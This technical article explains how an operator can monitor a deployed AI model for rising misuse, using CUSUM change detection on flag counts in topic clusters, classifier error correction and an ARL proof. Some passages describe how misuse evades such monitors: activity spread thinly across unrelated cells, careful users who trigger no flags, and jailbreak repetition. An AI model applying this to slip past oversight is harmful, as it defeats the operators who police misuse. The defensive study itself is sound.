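# Detecting when and where misuse of a deployed AI model rises: CUSUM monitoring with spatial scan statistics

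## Misuse rates, regions of prompts and alarms

Misuse monitoring means continuously checking traffic to a deployed AI model for signs that people are using it to do harm. One statistical approach combines two older tools. The CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") rule comes from factory quality control and detects when a rate has shifted. The spatial scan statistic comes from disease surveillance, where epidemiologists use it to search a map for the area with an excess of cases. Applied to conversations instead of patients, the two together should show an operator roughly when misuse rose and in what kind of prompts.

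Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts the cases in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) into seven areas: hacking, propaganda campaigns, fraud, the surveillance of people such as dissidents, work on conventional weapons, misuse of biology, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). No operator can look for all this by reading messages, because model providers handle millions of them a day, according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use Claude.

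Operators therefore rely on flags, which are marks that a misuse classifier (a smaller automated system trained to spot harmful content) or a human reviewer puts on conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports, staff review and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. The operator ends up with a very long list of conversations, a small share of which are flagged.

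That share can differ from the misuse rate, which is the share of conversations that really are misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that its reviewers can dismiss a flag as harmless because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), two detectors together flagged 3.00% of users' messages in conversation logs as harassment, jailbreak attempts or similar treatment of chatbots. The estimate fell to 0.90% after the researchers corrected for wrong flags. Detectors also miss harmful content. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety filter, which missed about one in nine harmful English cases. The filter flagged no harmless cases in three categories of harm, but the sample was so small that the false-positive rate could still be 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be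 correct.

The errors also cluster by topic. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged 31% of conversations in one group of "unconstrained" role-play and 60% in a group of requests for extreme uncensored novels. Because the rates vary this much, it makes sense to count each kind of prompt separately. The smallest unit counted is a cell, such as a group of conversations on one topic. A region is a set of related cells that the detector may report as the place where misuse has risen.

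Earlier work also grouped usage to find abuse. In *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a University of Cambridge poster, Javadi, Norval and colleagues proposed "misuse indicators" that would alert a provider to suspicious patterns of use, and they tried clustering customers by their usage. But a detector that counts flags can only find misuse that a person or system has flagged. One of the abuse networks in the *Clio* paper used many accounts to generate search-engine keywords, and no single conversation broke the rules. A classifier that judges conversations one at a time might flag none of them, and a detector that relies on those flags would then miss the network.

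### A rise in five cells out of 200

Suppose a model handles 100,000 conversations a day, which its operator sorts into 200 cells of 500 conversations each. On a normal day each cell produces one flag on average, so the operator sees about 200 flags, or 0.2% of conversations. These round numbers are illustrative, and real shares can be higher. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic as saying that the safeguards on one of its models trigger in under 5% of sessions.

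Now flags triple in five related cells, from 5 a day between them to 15. The daily total goes from 200 to 210.

Nobody would notice ten extra flags in a daily total that averages 200. If flags arrive independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and its standard deviation is the square root of its average. For the total that is √200, about 14 flags, so ten extra flags amount to 0.7 standard deviations. Roughly one normal day in four has 210 or more flags. The five cells alone average 5 flags a day, with a standard deviation of √5, about 2.2 flags, so the same ten extra flags amount to 4.5 standard deviations. A count of 15 or more in those cells would occur by chance about once in 4,400 days.

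Monitoring the total for longer is a poor substitute for monitoring the right cells. A persistent excess stands out more as the days add up, but only in proportion to the square root of their number, so the total needs 40 days to reach the 4.5 standard deviations that the five cells show in one day.

This comparison is too favorable for two reasons. First, flags do not arrive independently, since people copy prompts from each other and scripts resend the same prompt. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, 37.4% of flagged messages were exact duplicates of earlier flagged ones. If every flag in the example came with one copy of itself, the excess in the five cells would fall from 4.5 standard deviations to 3.2. Second, and more important, the calculation assumes the operator already knew which five cells to watch. There are about 2.5 billion ways to pick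 five cells out of 200, and on any day some of those sets will show an alarming excess by chance. The detector therefore considers only regions of related cells, and the scan statistic has to be adjusted for the number of regions searched.

### Three ways for the count to rise

Epidemiologists have long faced this difficulty. CDC's *Lesson 6*, part of a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines an outbreak as more cases than expected in a given area or group over a given period. The lesson also lists reasons why reported cases can exceed the expected number without an outbreak. The population may have grown (as in a resort or college town), doctors may be reporting more diligently, the case definition may have changed, or the diagnostic test may have improved.

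Flags behave in the same way. Three different events could each take the five cells from 5 flags a day to 15:

| Event in the five cells | Conversations a day | Flags a day | Share flagged | Actual misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 2,500 | 5 | 0.2% | normal |
| More traffic | 7,500 | 15 | 0.2% | unchanged |
| More misuse | 2,500 | 15 | 0.6% | higher |
| Changed classifier or model | 2,500 | 15 | 0.6% | unchanged |

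More traffic is the easiest explanation to rule out, provided the operator also records exposure, the number of conversations in each cell whether flagged or not. The mix of prompts also changes constantly; *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) documents natural drift over time and differences between groups of users. The operator therefore has to divide flags by conversations separately in each region, because dividing the overall totals does not remove the effect of a changing mix. If 500 more people a day took up the kind of role-play in which Anthropic's classifiers flagged 31% of conversations, they would add about 155 flags, and the overall share flagged would rise although no group of users had changed its behaviour.

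Knowing the exposure doesn't help the operator tell a rise in misuse from a change in the classifier, because everything the operator can count is the same in the last two rows of the table. A small change in the classifier is enough to produce the last row, since wrongly flagging an extra 0.4% of the 2,500 conversations adds ten flags.

Such changes don't affect all traffic evenly, so a local rise in flags doesn't necessarily point to users. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a particular way around the cyber safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. In August the company retrained a different classifier, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in testing this cut biology-related "fallbacks", where a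 flagged request goes to a less capable model, by about 85%. A detector that counted those flags could correctly have reported a local rise in coding and a steep local fall in biology, but both would have come from the classifiers rather than from users.

The model can also change. If the classifier reads answers as well as prompts, a new version that refuses less will produce more flags from the same users. A company that rents its model, unlike one that runs its own, may not know when the model is updated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 rented model endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights.

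People easily mistake a change in measurement for a change in behaviour. In the first half of 2025, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material received 485,000 reports marked as involving generative AI, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Newspapers wrote of a flood of AI-generated images, a misreading that lasted about half a year. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports. Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning its models' training data for copies of known material, with a deliberately over-inclusive threshold, and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

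Anthropic's own enforcement figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and its July update reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The count rose nearly eightfold, but the page has no traffic figure to compare it with. One hint about the cause is that successful appeals rose from 1,700 to 42,000, or from about 0.12% to 0.37% of all bans. Broader enforcement that made more mistakes would produce that pattern, but so would a more generous appeals process, and neither rules out a real surge in abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that its child-safety reports also rose, from about 75,000 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 a year later, again without an exposure figure. OpenAI also notes that several reports can concern the same user or the same piece of content.

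Flag counts alone can't distinguish a rise in misuse from a change in how it is measured. To tell them apart, an operator can log every change to the classifier and the model, run the old and new classifiers over the same stored conversations, or have people read a sample of the new flags. An alarm on flags is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate a region.

### Change points, alarms and delay

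The theory of such alarms grew out of quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Its aim, according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), is to detect a change as quickly as possible while keeping the risk of false detection tolerable. The change point is the unknown time at which the rate shifts. The alarm is the time at which the detector signals a change, using only the data received so far. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm.

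Raising a detector's threshold lengthens its ARL but also its delay, because more evidence has to accumulate before an alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with simulated noise whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a shift too small to see by eye. A CUSUM detector with a threshold of 2 detects the shift after 60 steps. With a threshold of 1, it would react sooner, but it gives a false alarm at step 112, before the shift occurs.

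For the five cells, we can calculate exactly how a simple rule performs if it looks at each day separately and raises an alarm when the cells' combined flags reach a threshold. With a threshold of 10, the rule gives a false alarm about once a month and needs 1.1 days of data on average to detect the tripling. With a threshold of 15, the ARL is 4,400 days, or twelve years, and the average wait is 1.9 days. With a threshold of 20, the ARL is thousands of years and the average wait is 8 days. The CUSUM rule offers a better trade-off because it carries evidence over from one day to the next, but raising its threshold to reduce false alarms still lengthens the wait.

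Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes to watch deployed language models in exactly this way. Yao Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech and one of the authors of the 2021 survey, argues that the useful question after release is whether the system's behaviour has changed, more than whether any one answer is good. In her scheme every completed interaction (the prompt, the response and any feedback) yields a score Z for some property such as safety or reliability. A detection statistic W summarises the scores up to time t, and the alarm time is

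τ = inf { t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b },

that is, the first moment at which W exceeds a threshold b. The operator chooses b to limit false alarms under normal behaviour. In the simplest version the scores follow one distribution before the change point and another after it. Xie expects real traffic to be less obliging, since users react to earlier answers and behaviour may go on shifting after the change.

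Xie's list of what can shift includes the prompts, the users, the model, its refusal policy and adversarial use, so it covers all three events that can raise a flag count. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, audit it, send cases to human reviewers or suspend a feature. The article is a short position piece and does not test a detector on data. It also considers only one sequence of scores. Xie mentions that the score could be a subgroup's error rate, but she does not say how to find the right subgroup if it isn't known in advance.

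An operator could run a separate alarm for every candidate region, but with the crude rule this means either frequent false alarms or slower detection. Suppose there are 1,000 regions, each with the same baseline as the five cells and, for simplicity, independent of one another. With the threshold at 15, each region gives a false alarm once in twelve years, so the operator gets one every four or five days. Raising the threshold to 20 reduces the operator's false alarms to one in about eight years, but it increases the average wait for a real alarm from 1.9 days to 8.

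## Turning live conversations into counts per region

The detector uses a table of counts. Each row covers one cell on one day and lists the number of flags and the exposure, which is the total number of conversations. In the running example, a typical row has 1 flag in 500 conversations. The operator runs a misuse classifier over every finished conversation and records a flag when the score passes a cut-off. A second model labels the conversation's topic, and a fixed rule assigns the conversation to one cell. At the end of each day, the operator totals the conversations and flags in each cell, then adds up the totals for the cells in a region to get its counts.

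The adding up is easy. Deciding what a cell is takes more thought, because prompts do not come with an address.

### From a conversation to a cell

Anthropic's Clio is a well-documented example, since Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and most of its settings. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, first writes a summary of at most two sentences describing what the user asked for, leaving out names and other identifying details. A second model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Finally, Claude reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then names the cluster.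 Tamkin and colleagues estimate that this costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so the operator in the example could afford to process a whole day's traffic.

In practice, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because knowing it would help abusers work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without forming their own cluster.

Clio sorts conversations well, but somewhat less accurately on harmful topics, which matter most here. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones. On a second set about harmful topics, the figure was 84%. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to Claude's evasiveness, poorer test data and overlapping categories. Misplaced conversations make a local rise harder to detect. If 16% of the ten extra flags in the example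 landed outside the five affected cells, the excess in those cells would drop from 4.5 to 3.8 standard deviations.

A cell describes a topic, which is weak evidence of intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that people often asked the company's models to help them recognise scams, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that this was three times as common as using the models to create scams. Most conversations in a "scams" cell may therefore come from potential victims. The operator can use the cell to decide where to look, but needs the flags to separate potential victims from scammers.

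### Fixing the partition before monitoring starts

Clustering the traffic afresh every night would keep the cells up to date but make their counts unreliable. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs of Clio, since renamed "Anthropic Insights", produce different clusters from the same data, so a cell's count could jump only because its borders had moved. Clusters drawn from the traffic under test may also happen to enclose a chance group of flags, but the false-alarm calculation assumes that the regions were drawn without reference to those flags. A new cell also has no history from which to estimate a baseline.

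The operator has to freeze the summary prompt, the embedding model, the cluster centres and any hierarchy built on them. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a drift monitor that works this way. The monitor runs k-means once on a baseline sample, keeps the centres and assigns every new text to the nearest one. It then compares the share of texts in each cluster with the baseline shares, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It uses clusters instead of a regular grid, which would work for one or two variables, because even halving each of an embedding's 768 coordinates would produce 2⁷⁶⁸ boxes, nearly all of them empty.

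One customer of this system, an online design platform, used it to monitor 1.3 million search queries over two and a half months against a baseline of 500,000. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high, mostly because of a single cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. The frozen clusters located the drift correctly, but its cause was a change in how the data pipeline handled such queries rather than a change in what users searched for.

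Gupta and colleagues saw little benefit from using more than six to ten clusters, far fewer than Clio's thousands, but they were testing for big shifts, such as a sample with 60% of its texts from one category. Detecting a rise confined to 2.5% of traffic requires much smaller cells. They advise adding clusters as long as each still holds enough data. For misuse, the scarce data are the flags, and with 2,000 cells instead of 200, the average cell in the example would produce only one flag every ten days.

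A frozen partition handles new kinds of prompts badly because it assigns every prompt to the nearest centre, however distant. New uses therefore fall into old cells and change their flag rates. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, its staff had a model pick out the conversations that used this ability and ran Clio on them separately. A standing detector could instead set a distance limit and put prompts beyond it in an "unassigned" cell with its own flags and exposure. If that cell keeps growing, the partition is out of date. The operator can then build a new partition, sort several weeks of stored conversations into it to obtain baselines, and run both partitions for a while.

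How quickly a partition becomes outdated probably depends on the kind of use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, had recent OpenAI models write new final answers, and used the results to predict how often 19 kinds of bad behaviour occur in current ChatGPT traffic. For three recent models, the predictions were within roughly a factor of three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out long tasks. The old conversations were still a fair guide to ordinary chat, but agentic use had barely existed when people wrote them.

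### Which conversations count as exposure

The mix of topics can shift substantially within months. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, educational tasks rose from about 9% of Claude use at the start of 2025 to more than 12% by August, while business and financial operations fell from 6% to 3%. At 100,000 conversations a day and a constant flag rate of 0.2%, the growth in educational use alone would raise the number of flagged educational conversations from 18 a day to 24.

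Exposure should include only conversations that could have produced a flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. Including such traffic in the exposure would make the flag rate look too low, and switching the classifiers on would then look like a surge in misuse.

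The rate also depends on whether the operator counts conversations or messages. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations and sometimes sampled Claude's answers, and sampling answers gave long conversations a better chance of selection. An operator who counts flagged messages but divides by conversations will see the rate rise whenever conversations get longer. Repeated messages also complicate the count, especially among jailbreaks. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, 66% of flagged jailbreaks were repeats. Counting each distinct prompt at most once per day would help, but it would also undercount a real campaign that relied on repetition.

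Some conversations belong in several cells. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span multiple topics, but its tool assigns each conversation to one cluster. When Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries by hand, those of long, mixed conversations sometimes left out requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. One harmful request in a long programming conversation could therefore move the whole conversation out of the coding cell, making misuse in that cell look lower than it is. Counts remain comparable from day to day only if this tendency stays constant, which is another reason to freeze the summarising model.

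Even in a very large study, a change in a rate is hard to interpret if the mix of conversations in the denominator may have changed too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in topics such as relationships and health. To study change over time, they used conversations on which users had left feedback, and there the problem seemed to grow, particularly after May 2025. They could not say why, because new models had come out at about that time and the kind of person who leaves feedback may also have changed.

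### A geography for prompts

Epidemiologists form candidate regions by grouping a place on a map with the places around it. An operator has to construct equivalent regions, and the choice of regions limits what the detector can report.

The simplest choice is to treat each cluster as its own region, which gives 200 candidates in the example. The detector then tests each cluster separately, so the tripling in five related clusters would register as five separate rises from 1 flag to 3. A normal cluster reaches 3 or more flags on 8% of days. About 16 of the 200 clusters would therefore do so on an ordinary day, and the five would not stand out.

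A second option is to group cells by distance, as on a map. Starting from each cluster centre, the operator adds the nearest other centre, then the next nearest, up to some limit. With a limit of 20 cells, this gives at most 4,000 candidates, compared with the 2.5 billion possible sets of five. Such a region can cross the border between two topics and can match the five cells exactly if they are close neighbours. But it has no ready-made name, so someone has to read the cluster titles and work out what they have in common.

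The third option is a tree of topics. Clio builds one by grouping similar clusters into neighbourhoods averaging 40 clusters, prompting Claude to suggest broader categories for each neighbourhood, merging duplicates and assigning every cluster to one parent. It repeats this until a few top-level categories remain. If the 200 cells sat under 40 middle categories and 8 top ones, the detector would have 248 candidate regions, each with a name, and a version of the scan statistic designed for trees could search them. The weakness is that every cell has only one parent. If the five cells were split between two middle categories, the smallest branch containing all of them would be a top-level one with 25 cells and a baseline of 25 flags. Ten extra flags there would amount to 2 standard deviations, instead of 4.5 for the five cells alone.

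Cluster names can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's naming prompts slightly favour names that describe harmful behaviour, and the company warns in an appendix that the results tend to reflect the worst interpretation. For example, ordinary legal guidance can end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". An operator who reads only the name of a region that triggered an alarm may think the evidence of misuse is stronger than it is.

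Distance between embeddings is also a weaker guide to where a problem will spread than physical distance. Neighbouring districts share water and buses, which can carry an outbreak from one to the next. A jailbreak spreads because people pass it on, and it may work equally well for unrelated topics. Distances between embeddings also depend on the embedding model. Gupta and colleagues found that Word2Vec, an older method, was consistently poor at detecting drift that newer models picked up.

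Distances between embeddings also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If points are scattered at random, with each coordinate drawn from a bell curve, the standard deviation of the distances between pairs is about 52% of their average in two dimensions but only 2.6% in 768, so nearly all the points are about equally far apart. Real embeddings are less extreme because their coordinates record overlapping information. Gupta and colleagues gained little from using more than about 256 of them. Near neighbours still tend to be related, but the ranking of moderately distant clusters is less reliable, and large regions depend on that ranking. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clean gaps, so the borders between them are partly arbitrary anyway. Distances on the two-dimensional maps that such tools display are also unreliable, because flattening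 768 dimensions into two distorts them.

### Misuse that no region contains

Some misuse has no single location in a space of topics. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to research targets, register internet domains, run phishing campaigns, rebuild malware after security products had detected it, and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A topic partition would scatter this work over several distant cells. If the operation produced ten extra flags a day, spread evenly over ten unrelated cells, each cell would go from 1 flag a day to 2, and no candidate region would look unusual.

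Careful users may not produce any flags. In a passage from its September 2026 report that Common Dreams quotes, Anthropic says sophisticated actors in biology ask for help in ways that look plausibly beneficial, but that analysing the interactions in context can reveal clear warning signs. OpenAI similarly says, in a threat report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, that it focuses on patterns of behaviour by threat actors more than on isolated interactions. Both companies track accounts, which a table of topics doesn't record.

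An operator can recover part of this with a second partition. In Clio, the question the summarising model is asked determines which conversations end up close together, and Tamkin and colleagues mention asking about the user's prompting style instead of the topic. They found one network of accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. A partition by style would keep such a network together even if it moved between topics. But each extra partition adds regions to the search, which raises the threshold for an alarm.

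Exposure can help reveal misuse even without flags. Heavy traffic from a group of accounts reselling access to Claude helped Clio detect them. Clustering alone also revealed violations of Anthropic's rules in the three outside studies described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The company says it passes such findings to its Safeguards team. But the paper's appendix advises against using cluster size to measure how common a harm is, and recommends a classifier with fixed categories instead.

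### From flag rates to misuse rates

A flag rate mixes correct flags with wrong ones. Let m be the misuse rate, s the classifier's sensitivity (the share of misuse it flags) and p its false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it flags). The flag rate f is then

f = s × m + p × (1 − m), which gives m = (f − p) / (s − p).

If the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a flag rate of 0.2% implies a misuse rate of 0.001/0.799, or about 0.125%. On average, half of the 5 flags a day in the five cells are false positives, even though the classifier passes 99.9% of harmless conversations.

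This changes how a rise should be read. If misuse in the five cells tripled, flags would only double, from 5 to 10, because the false ones would stay where they were. For flags to triple, misuse would have to rise fivefold. A fivefold rise in the false-positive rate does exactly the same:

| In the five cells (2,500 conversations a day) | Misuse rate | False-positive rate | Flags a day | Correct flags |
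|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 0.125% | 0.1% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Five times the misuse | 0.626% | 0.1% | 15 | 12.5 |
| Five times the false-positive rate | 0.125% | 0.5% | 15 | 2.5 |

The same is true within any one of those cells, where flags rise from 1 to 3 either way. Higher sensitivity could not cause that rise here, because catching every case of misuse would add only 0.6 flags a day.

In principle, the operator could use the formula to correct for false positives, but the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, p. With the same flag rate of 0.2%, the misuse rate would be 0.25% if there were no false positives and zero if p were 0.2%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 harmless conversations with reliable labels. Because classifier errors vary by topic, the operator would need a separate sample of that size for each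 kind of prompt. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounted for only about half of the variation in the other across clusters.

The operator also can't safely reuse error rates measured on a test set. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) cautions that a classifier's calibration depends on the mix of data and may not carry over to live traffic. Language models used as judges can greatly overestimate how much content is harmful. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), they often labelled 60–70% of sentences harmful in datasets where the true share was 10–40%.

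Human labels are a more direct way to tell the last two rows of the table apart. A reviewer who reads the 15 flagged conversations should find 12 or 13 real cases if misuse has risen, and only 2 or 3 if the classifier has changed. If there are too many flagged conversations to read, reviewers can read a random sample, rather than picking the ones that look suspicious.

Flagged conversations reveal nothing about what the classifier missed, so estimating the misuse rate also requires a random sample of unflagged ones:

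m = f × (share of flagged that are misuse) + (1 − f) × (share of unflagged that are misuse).

This version needs neither s nor p, but the second sample must be large. In the example, about one unflagged conversation in 4,000 is misuse, so a reviewer would have to read 12,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic to 100,000 conversations, where the rate has to be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing a case. They used at least about 200,000 conversations per model for their estimates on live traffic.

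The sample is too large for people to read by hand, and *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* adds that routine reading exposes users' conversations to reviewers. A model can label the sample instead, as in the Clio study, where Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations. But the model's labels have their own sensitivity and false-positive rate, so it makes sense to save most of the human reading for flags in regions with an alarm. The operator should also have people label a few randomly chosen flags from every region on ordinary days, because finding that 3 of 15 flags are correct means little without knowing the earlier share.

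## The CUSUM rule: deciding when a rate has changed

The operator must decide when a run of high daily counts in a region justifies an alarm. The control charts that Walter Shewhart developed for factories judge each measurement separately, which keeps them simple but can make them unacceptably slow to detect small changes (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM rule, which adds up the evidence from successive measurements. Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run and worked well, and proofs that it was the best possible came only in 1971 and 1986.

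The basic rule monitors a single count and requires known flag rates before and after the change. Extensions run many CUSUMs at once or estimate the rates from the data.

### From a likelihood ratio to a running sum

Page's rule compares two explanations of the counts X₁, …, X_t seen so far. Either nothing has changed, or the rate rose to a known higher level on some day k. Let f₀(x) be the probability of a daily count of x at the normal rate and f₁(x) its probability at the raised rate. The two explanations agree about every day before k, so those days cancel when we divide one likelihood by the other. What remains is a product over the days since k:

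[f₁(X_k) / f₀(X_k)] × … × [f₁(X_t) / f₀(X_t)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write Z_i for the log-likelihood ratio ln[f₁(X_i) / f₀(X_i)], which is the evidence from day i in nats (natural-log units). The operator does not know k, so the rule uses whichever starting day makes the sum largest:

W_t = max over k of (Z_k + … + Z_t), or 0 if all these sums are negative.

This looks as if it requires trying every possible starting day again each evening. It doesn't, because today's evidence Z_t appears in every sum that includes today. The starting day that was best yesterday is therefore still the best of the earlier ones, unless the total has fallen below zero, in which case it is better to discard the past and start afresh. This gives

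W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t), with W₀ = 0,

and the operator raises an alarm on the first day that W_t reaches the threshold b. The only number to store from one day to the next is W.

The rule works because Z is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it, so W keeps falling back to zero until the change and then climbs.

### The increment for daily counts

For a Poisson count the increment is simple. Suppose the baseline for the day is μ and the change multiplies it by r. The ratio of the two Poisson probabilities of seeing X flags is r^X × e^{−(r−1)μ}, so

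Z = X ln r − (r − 1) μ.

For the five cells, μ is 5 and r is 3. Each flag adds ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, and each day subtracts 10. A day is evidence for a tripling if it has at least 10 flags, and evidence against it otherwise.

The operator should recompute μ every day from that day's exposure. If traffic in the five cells triples while the flag rate stays the same, μ rises from 5 to 15, and 15 flags give an increment of 16.5 − 30, or −13.5 nats. On a day with normal traffic, the same 15 flags would give an increment of 6.5 nats.

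Here are six illustrative days, with flags tripling from day 5 and an alarm threshold of 6.9:

| Day | Flags in the five cells | Increment Z | W at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −5.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | +2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | +4.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 14 | +5.4 | 9.7, alarm |

Day 3 was high by chance, and the sum returned to zero after an ordinary day 4. Days 5 and 6 together raised the alarm, although a rule that required 15 flags in a single day would have missed both. At the alarm, the data were about 15,700 times (e^9.66) as likely if the rate had tripled on day 5 as if it had not changed.

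That figure is not the odds that misuse has risen, because the rule uses the starting day that makes the ratio largest and checks W against the threshold b every day. To know how often W reaches b by chance, the operator needs a result about the ARL.

### Why the ARL is at least e^b

The proof uses a close relative of W called the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Where CUSUM takes the largest of the likelihood ratios over possible starting days, this statistic adds them all up. With L_i = e^{Z_i} for the likelihood ratio of day i,

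R_t = L₁L₂…L_t + L₂…L_t + … + L_t.

*An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) gives the recursion R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) L_t, starting from R₀ = 0.

W and R can be explained with a casino that offers fair odds on each day's count. A new gambler arrives each morning with one dollar and bets all their money every day that the rate has risen. Each day's bet multiplies a gambler's money by L. R is the total money held by all the gamblers so far, and the richest has e^W dollars whenever W is above zero.

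The argument then takes four steps.

1. If nothing has changed, the expected value of L is exactly 1. To compute it, multiply each possible ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) by its probability f₀(x) and add up. The f₀ terms cancel, which leaves the sum of f₁(x) over all x, and probabilities sum to 1. The bets are fair.

2. The expected value of R_t, given everything up to yesterday, is therefore 1 + R_{t−1}. The combined fortune grows on average by the one dollar that the newcomer brings. It follows that R_t − t is a martingale, which means that its expected value tomorrow always equals its value today.

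3. A martingale that starts at zero still has an expected value of zero if we stop it at a time chosen from the data so far, provided that time has a fixed upper limit. Let T be the day of the CUSUM alarm, and stop on day T or day n, whichever comes first. Then the expected value of R at that moment equals the expected number of days elapsed.

4. At the alarm, W is at least b, so the richest gambler alone has at least e^b dollars, and the combined fortune R is at least as large. The expected number of days elapsed is therefore at least e^b × P(T ≤ n). As n grows, P(T ≤ n) approaches 1 (if it did not, the ARL would be infinite), and so

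ARL ≥ e^b.

For an ARL of at least 1,000 days, the operator sets b = ln 1,000, or about 6.9. *Testing randomness* (2019) also deduces guarantees for CUSUM from the fact that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule raises alarms more often.

Gary Lorden reached the bound differently in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that he treated CUSUM as a series of separate tests, with a new one starting at every step. If each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the expected time to the first false alarm is at least 1/α. This holds for any valid sequential test, including those without a likelihood ratio. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes how the same construction can turn its test for a rise in a deployed model's error rate into a change detector.

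The bound is conservative. For the five cells with b = 6.9, the actual ARL is about 9,000 days. It exceeds the bound because counts come in whole flags, so W usually jumps well past the threshold, and because R also includes all the other gamblers' money.

An ARL is also only an average, and *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* warns that it may not capture the whole risk of a false alarm. The time until a CUSUM false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so a detector with a true ARL of 1,000 days has about a 31% chance of a false alarm in its first year.

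### How long detection takes

After the change, W gains a steady amount per day on average. That amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence I, which is the expected value of Z when the raised rate is the true one. Since W has to climb from about zero to b,

delay ≈ b / I.

For Poisson counts that rise from μ₀ to μ₁, I = μ₁ ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀). With ten extra flags a day and b = 6.9, the delay depends enormously on which count the operator watches:

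| Count the operator watches | Flags a day before and after | Nats a day | b / I |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 cells | 200 → 210 | 0.246 | 28 days |
| A topic branch of 25 cells that includes the five | 25 → 35 | 1.78 | 3.9 days |
| The five affected cells | 5 → 15 | 6.48 | 1.1 days |
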